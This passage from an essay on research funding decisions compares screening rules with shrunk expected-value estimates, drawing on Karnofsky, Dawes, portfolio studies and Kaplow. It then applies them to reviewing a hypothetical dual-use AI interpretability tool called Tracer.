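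If the error is only 2, the estimate gets half the weight, and anything below −1 reverses the decision. That happens with 24% of projects. The average value that the funder gets from each proposal shows how much this matters:

| How the funder decides | Error of 10 | Error of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Approve every project | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Approve if the estimate is above zero | 0.69 | 1.17 |
| Approve if the best guess is above zero | 1.00 | 1.20 |

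With the larger error, a funder who takes estimates literally loses almost a third of the value, because they reject nearly half the projects more or less at random. Weighting the estimates properly avoids that loss but gains less than a thousandth of a unit over the fixed rule, which would hardly justify the estimator's time. With the smaller error, the estimates add a fifth. Estimates taken literally do worse than the rule once their error exceeds about 3.3.

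### Karnofsky's argument and the choice of a prior

GiveWell co-founder Holden Karnofsky used the same formula in *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011), where he criticised donors who multiply rough guesses and give to whichever charity comes out highest. He compared this to choosing a restaurant with three reviews averaging 5 stars over one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75. The website BeerAdvocate avoids this mistake by adding ten imaginary reviews to every beer, each with the site's average score of 3.66. A beer with three five-star reviews then scores only 3.97, while one with a hundred five-star reviews scores 4.88.

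Karnofsky's most striking example is a stranger who demands $10 and threatens to harm an enormous number of people if he doesn't get it. Let the prior mean be 0 and the spread 1, and suppose the stranger's claim implies that paying is worth *X*, with an error as large as *X* itself. The best guess is then:

*X* / (*X*² + 1)

This is 0.5 when *X* is 1, about 0.1 when *X* is 10, and 0.001 when *X* is 1,000. A bigger claim therefore deserves less attention if its error grows with it. Someone who assumed a 99.99% chance that the stranger was lying would value the payment at 0.0001*X*, which has no upper limit. Karnofsky concludes that such discounts can look very cautious and still be far too small. The same adjustment is a standard remedy for the optimizer's curse. Coverage Critic's *The optimizer’s curse & wrong-way reductions* (2019) points out that informal comparisons between charities also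 have the features that cause the curse.

The philosopher Toby Ord replied that Karnofsky was treating two questions as one: whether to maximise expected value and how to calculate it. Ord accepted the adjustment but thought donors should still choose the option with the highest expected value after making it. Dario Amodei, who worked out the mathematics for Karnofsky years before leading Anthropic, thought the practical question mattered just as much. He said a historian could in principle explain the Second World War by simulating every particle on Earth, but would learn nothing from trying. He thought explicit calculations of expected value often failed in a similar way, and that rough concepts such as good incentives or social stability could work better.

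Choosing the prior is harder. BeerAdvocate can look up the average score of its beers, but Karnofsky admits that nobody knows the average good done by charities, or even which charities to average over. He believes BeerAdvocate once gave its prior more weight, and recalls that the rankings changed dramatically when it stopped. David Barry, a commenter, showed how much the result depends on the assumed spread among charities. He took an estimate that treating a parasitic disease saves a life for $100, and assumed that this figure came from the best 5% of charities. A typical charity would then save a life for about $4,500 if the middle 95% of charities differ by a factor of 10,000, but for about $260 if they differ by a factor of ten.

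Priors matter even more when people disagree about the sign. Suppose one funder's prior mean is +1 and another's is −1, with the same spread of 2. If the estimate's error is 10, they make opposite decisions on any estimate between −25 and +25, which covers almost every estimate they will see. If the error is 2, they disagree only between −1 and +1. Much of the argument between Conjecture and Shah was about the sign of the prior, and a rough estimate for one project could not have settled it.

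### Rare disasters

The normal distribution in the first example practically rules out disasters, since a project worth −20 would be more than ten standard deviations below the average. Suppose instead that one project in 1,000 does 2,000 units of harm and the rest are still worth +1 on average. The overall average is then about −1, so the best fixed rule is to refuse every project.

A rough estimate is far more useful in this case, because an error of 10 can't hide a harm of 2,000. If estimators recognise every disaster, the funder can refuse those projects, approve the others and recover nearly the whole +1. But if they overlook half of the disasters, the resulting harm cancels out all the benefit. An estimate can therefore be worth making to find rare, enormous harms, provided that the estimators think of the ways such harms could happen.

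Ord made a related objection to Karnofsky's example of the stranger, arguing that values in such cases don't follow a normal or log-normal distribution. Karnofsky thought those distributions were a reasonable approximation and that most of his argument didn't depend on them. The researcher Nick Beckstead later found a simple case in which this kind of averaging fails. One model puts an action's value at 1,000, give or take 10, and another at 10,000, give or take 100. Weighting them by their precision gives 1,089, although the second model implies the value is almost certainly far higher. When two estimates differ by much more than their stated errors allow, at least one of those errors is wrong, and someone needs to find out which before averaging the estimates.

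### Sequence and cluster thinking

Three years later, in GiveWell's *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* (2014), Karnofsky described two ways to reach a decision. In sequence thinking, a person makes a best guess for every step of a single model and accepts the result. In cluster thinking, a person looks at the decision from several perspectives, such as a calculation, expert opinion and the record of similar projects, and limits the influence of any that are very uncertain. If a shaky argument implies that one cause is 100,000 times as promising as another, a cluster thinker gives the argument no more weight than if it had implied a factor of ten.

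In one of Karnofsky's examples, a charity that vaccinates children is compared with one that does research to make space colonisation more likely. A sequence thinker can cut the estimate for space colonisation by 95%, then by 75%, 80% and 95% again, and still conclude that the space charity is better, because the original number is so large. A cluster thinker considers the same facts but counts the calculation as one uncertain point in favour of the space charity, and chooses vaccination because the more reliable evidence favours it. Karnofsky thinks cluster thinking leads to better decisions because a single missing or badly wrong number can ruin a chain of reasoning. He values sequence thinking for finding new ideas and exposing assumptions to criticism, and thinks the world needs more of it.

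Screening rules fit easily into cluster thinking, since "projects like this have turned out badly" is one of the perspectives it weighs. But critics who commented on Karnofsky's essay pointed out a danger that applies especially to safety. Robert Wiblin imagined scientists discovering that the universe is 10²² times larger than anyone thought. The case for space colonisation would become vastly stronger, but a cluster thinker who had already given colonisation the maximum score for importance would not change the decision. Wiblin suspected that cluster thinking fails less often than sequence thinking, but that it fails where the stakes are highest. Karnofsky disagreed, arguing that his examples of impaired judgement and fanaticism show that sequence thinking's errors can be severe as well as more frequent.

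Beckstead objected that the concern that an action could cause a nuclear meltdown should be able to outweigh concerns that it would be weird, rude or against company policy, even if the meltdown is the least certain of these. This suggests that a funder of safety research should limit the weight of speculative benefits more strictly than that of speculative catastrophes. A funder who did so would stop some good projects, and would have to decide how plausible a catastrophe must be before it counts.

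Cluster thinking is also hard to check. Helen Toner noted that someone with many reasons can look like someone who is rationalising, because both respond to a refuted argument by offering another. Karnofsky agreed that he often mistook one for the other. Owen Cotton-Barratt suggested treating disagreement between models as a reason to re-examine the assumptions, which is useful advice for a reviewer whose rule and estimate lead to opposite conclusions.

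### Formulas, experts and equal weights

In 1954, the psychologist Paul Meehl published a book on whether experts or statistical formulas predict better. *Implementation of algorithms in pattern & impression evidence* describes the book as a review of twenty studies, on subjects including academic performance and parole violations, in which formulas consistently did better. Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, argued that even crude formulas beat experts.

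In one of Dawes's examples, an admissions committee's ratings of applicants to the University of Oregon's graduate psychology program correlated at only 0.19 with professors' later ratings of the same students. A formula based on test scores, earlier grades and the selectivity of the student's college correlated at 0.38 when its weights were fitted to past students, and at 0.48 when the three measures had equal weight. The comparison with the committee is weak because it covers only 23 of the 111 students, but Dawes cites many other studies with similar results.

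Dawes argues that people are good at choosing what to look for but bad at combining what they find. In a study of 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, doctors recorded features of each biopsy and then rated the overall severity of the disease. Their overall ratings did not predict how long the patients lived, but a formula based on the recorded features did. Weights fitted to data pick up chance patterns, and Dawes reports that they need 15 or 20 observations per feature before they predict better than equal weights.

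Formulas tend to predict more accurately than experts, but the advantage is often small. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) combined studies of human health and behaviour and found formulas about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, formulas were substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies and experts in 6% to 16%. In the rest, the two were about equally accurate. *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting* mentions that several scholars have proposed having people choose the features and a model combine them.

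Investors face a similar choice between estimating the best mix of assets and dividing their money equally. *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification* (DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal, 2009) compared 14 methods of choosing a portfolio with the rule of putting the same amount into each asset. None of the 14 consistently beat the rule across seven datasets. To choose the best mix, an investor must estimate every asset's average return and how the assets move together, and the errors in these estimates outweighed the gains from optimisation. With 25 assets, the methods would need about 3,000 months (250 years) of data to do better than equal shares.

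Gelmini and Uberti (2024), in *The equally weighted portfolio still remains a challenging benchmark*, repeated the comparison with 20 more years of data. They measured performance by the Sharpe ratio, which is the return above that of a safe investment, divided by volatility. For a set of American industry portfolios, the classic optimised mix had a ratio of 0.55 when they calculated it with hindsight, but 0.06 when they used only data available at the time. Equal shares achieved 0.22. In another dataset, however, the optimised mix reached 0.42 and equal shares only 0.19, and more methods beat the equal-shares rule than in the original study.

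Combining a rule with an estimate may work better than using either alone. In *Markowitz Meets Talmud*, Tu and Zhou (2011) combined equal shares with optimised portfolios and beat equal shares in most scenarios. Their method resembles the weighted average, with equal shares as the prior and the optimised portfolio as the estimate. In *Why Naive 1/N Diversification Is Not So Naive*, Yuan and Zhou find that such combinations work when there are few assets. When there are many, investors need to add a different source of profit to the rule.

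These studies support using a scored checklist with a few well-chosen features and roughly equal weights, rather than a panel's overall impression or a finely tuned calculation. But none of them compares a screening rule with an explicit estimate of a project's harm, which is itself a formula with guesses as inputs. The researchers also had feedback that reviewers of research mostly lack. They could find out which formula worked because professors eventually rated the students, the patients died, and the portfolios made or lost money.

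Dawes considered cases without feedback. An admissions committee might want to predict how fulfilled applicants will be in their profession, but it would have to wait at least 20 years to find out. Dawes proposed choosing features that almost certainly predict the outcome in a known direction and adding them up. This is harder for safety research, where people often disagree about whether a feature counts for or against a project. If Tracer explains a model very clearly, that counts in its favour for the auditor and against it for the engineer. Reviewers could still use features that clearly count one way, such as whether the team can limit access to the tool, but those may not be the most important.

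### When writing a rule pays

Rules also have drawbacks. Kaplow (1992) analyses a similar choice in law in *Rules versus Standards*. A speed limit is a rule because drivers know in advance what it forbids, whereas a duty to drive safely is a standard because a court decides afterwards what it means. Kaplow argues that rules usually take more work to create, while standards take more work to interpret each time somebody applies them. An explicit estimate is like a standard because assessors must repeat most of the work for every project.

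Let *F* be the cost of writing a rule, *r* the cost of applying it to one project, and *q* the cost of making one estimate. If the rule makes worse decisions than the estimates would, let *h* be the average cost of its additional mistakes per project. The rule is cheaper over *n* projects if:

*n* × (*q* − *r* − *h*) > *F*

Suppose that a rule takes 600 hours to write and two hours to apply to each project, while an estimate takes 80 hours per project. If the rule causes no additional mistakes, it saves time overall by the eighth project. If its additional mistakes do as much harm as losing 30 hours per project, it takes 13 projects for the rule to become the better choice. If they do as much harm as losing 78 hours or more per project, it never does.

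Stanford's panel reviewed 41 proposals in its first year, enough to justify writing rules for the concerns that kept coming up. A decision like the one about cryptographic weaknesses in December 2026 is so rare that a detailed rule might never apply to a second case. The calculation also assumes that cases stay alike. If AI research changes so quickly that reviewers must rewrite the rule every year, they incur *F* every year.

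Kaplow adds that people are more likely to follow a rule if they can easily work out what it requires before they act. This matters to the Tracer team, which wants to know what is required of it before spending eighteen months on the tool. The 2026 American biosecurity policy is vaguely worded, which makes this harder for scientists than it should be under a rule.

### Combined procedures

Reviewers can combine the two methods by screening every project with a rule and making estimates only for those it flags. If a screen flags 1,013 of 20,000 papers, as in the earlier example, estimates at 80 hours each take about 81,000 hours instead of 1.6 million. However, reviewers then make no estimates for the harmful papers that the screen misses.

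The weighted average also implies that estimates are most useful for close calls. An estimate with an error of 10 adds less than 0.001 units to the value of an average decision when the prior mean is +1. When the prior mean is zero, it adds 0.16 units, over 200 times as much. A screen should therefore sort projects into clear approvals, clear refusals and cases that need an estimate. The 2026 biosecurity policy roughly follows this approach, banning the most dangerous work and having a board review uncertain cases. Where rare disasters are possible, reviewers should also look for them among the apparently clear approvals.

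Letting people overrule the result is riskier. Prison systems in the United States and elsewhere that score offenders' risk by formula often let staff depart from the score. *Betting Against the Odds* calls this power important but largely understudied. The results of Grove and colleagues suggest that frequent overrides would remove much of a formula's advantage, though a reviewer may know a decisive fact that the formula leaves out. A funder that allows overrides should record the reason for each one and later compare the outcomes it can observe.

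A second safeguard is to fix the inputs before anyone sees the result, because knowing the answer can change what people report. One person could estimate Tracer's share of safety progress and another its share of capability progress, and both could seal their figures before a third does the calculation. *The surprising power of simple predictions* (Harford, 2026) retells Dawes's best-known example, in which a couple's rate of sex minus their rate of arguments predicts how happy they say they are. The correlation was 0.40 in one study, but 0.81 in another where the couples probably rated their happiness after counting both. Sealing the inputs doesn't remove honest optimism, and an experienced estimator can often guess which figures will pass. If the result looks absurd, the reviewers may revise an input, but they should keep the original figure beside the new one.

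Outsiders can set the exchange rate because it depends on the state of the world, which the Tracer team has no special knowledge of, and is the same for every project at a given date. A funder could ask a panel with no grants at stake to publish a value once a year, before applications open, so that nobody can choose it to favour a particular project. This also spreads the work of estimating the rate over many projects, in line with Kaplow's argument. But the panel's members may share the funder's assumptions, and the inequality for a project's net effect is so sensitive to the exchange rate that the panel should publish a range.

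The last safeguard is to ask for more evidence when a step can't be reversed. Karnofsky's similar rule of thumb is to demand more evidence the more action someone asks of him. In the first example, testing each tool before release, with an error of 2, raises the average value from 1.00 to 1.20 units, so waiting is worthwhile if the delay reduces that value by less than 0.20. Even a perfect test would raise the average only to 1.40, which limits how long anyone should wait. A team that could withdraw a harmful tool after release would need less evidence beforehand, because it could learn from experience. If several groups could release the same tool, the unilateralist's curse is another reason to require more evidence.

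### One procedure for Tracer

Suppose a funder believes that tools like Tracer are worth two hours of safety progress on average, with a spread of four hours. At the panel's exchange rate of 10, Tracer's two invented capability shares imply a net gain of about seven hours or a net loss of almost nine. If the error in such early estimates is 20 hours, the estimates get 4% of the weight. The best guess is then a gain of 2.2 hours in the good case and 1.6 in the bad one, so the funder can let the project start under a simple rule that the team keeps the code private until a second review.

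By that review, the team has a working tool. Because Tracer could make training cheaper, the screen flags it for an estimate. Outside testers compare models trained with and without Tracer, auditors compare their own results in the same way, and both groups seal their figures. Suppose these tests reduce the error to four hours, so that the estimate gets half the weight. A measured gain of seven hours now gives a best guess of +4.5, and a loss of nearly nine gives −3.4. Whether to publish now depends on which of these results the tests produce, although neither would have changed the decision to start.

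Nobody can take back published code, so the funder might also require the chance of net harm to be below 10%. After the tests, the remaining uncertainty has a standard deviation of about 2.8 hours. With a best guess of +4.5 hours, the chance of harm is 6%, so the team can publish. If the measured value were zero, the best guess would still be +1 hour, but the chance of harm would be 36%, so the team would keep the code private and run another test.

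The procedure has two weak points. A funder with a prior of −2 hours would refuse to let the project start, and would still estimate a 19% chance of harm after the good test result. The tests also leave out censorship and misplaced trust, which the reviewers would have to consider separately. Delay is a further concern. An equivalent tool may appear six months after Tracer, so a three-month test would use up half of that lead. The team could save some of that time by giving selected auditors private access during the tests.
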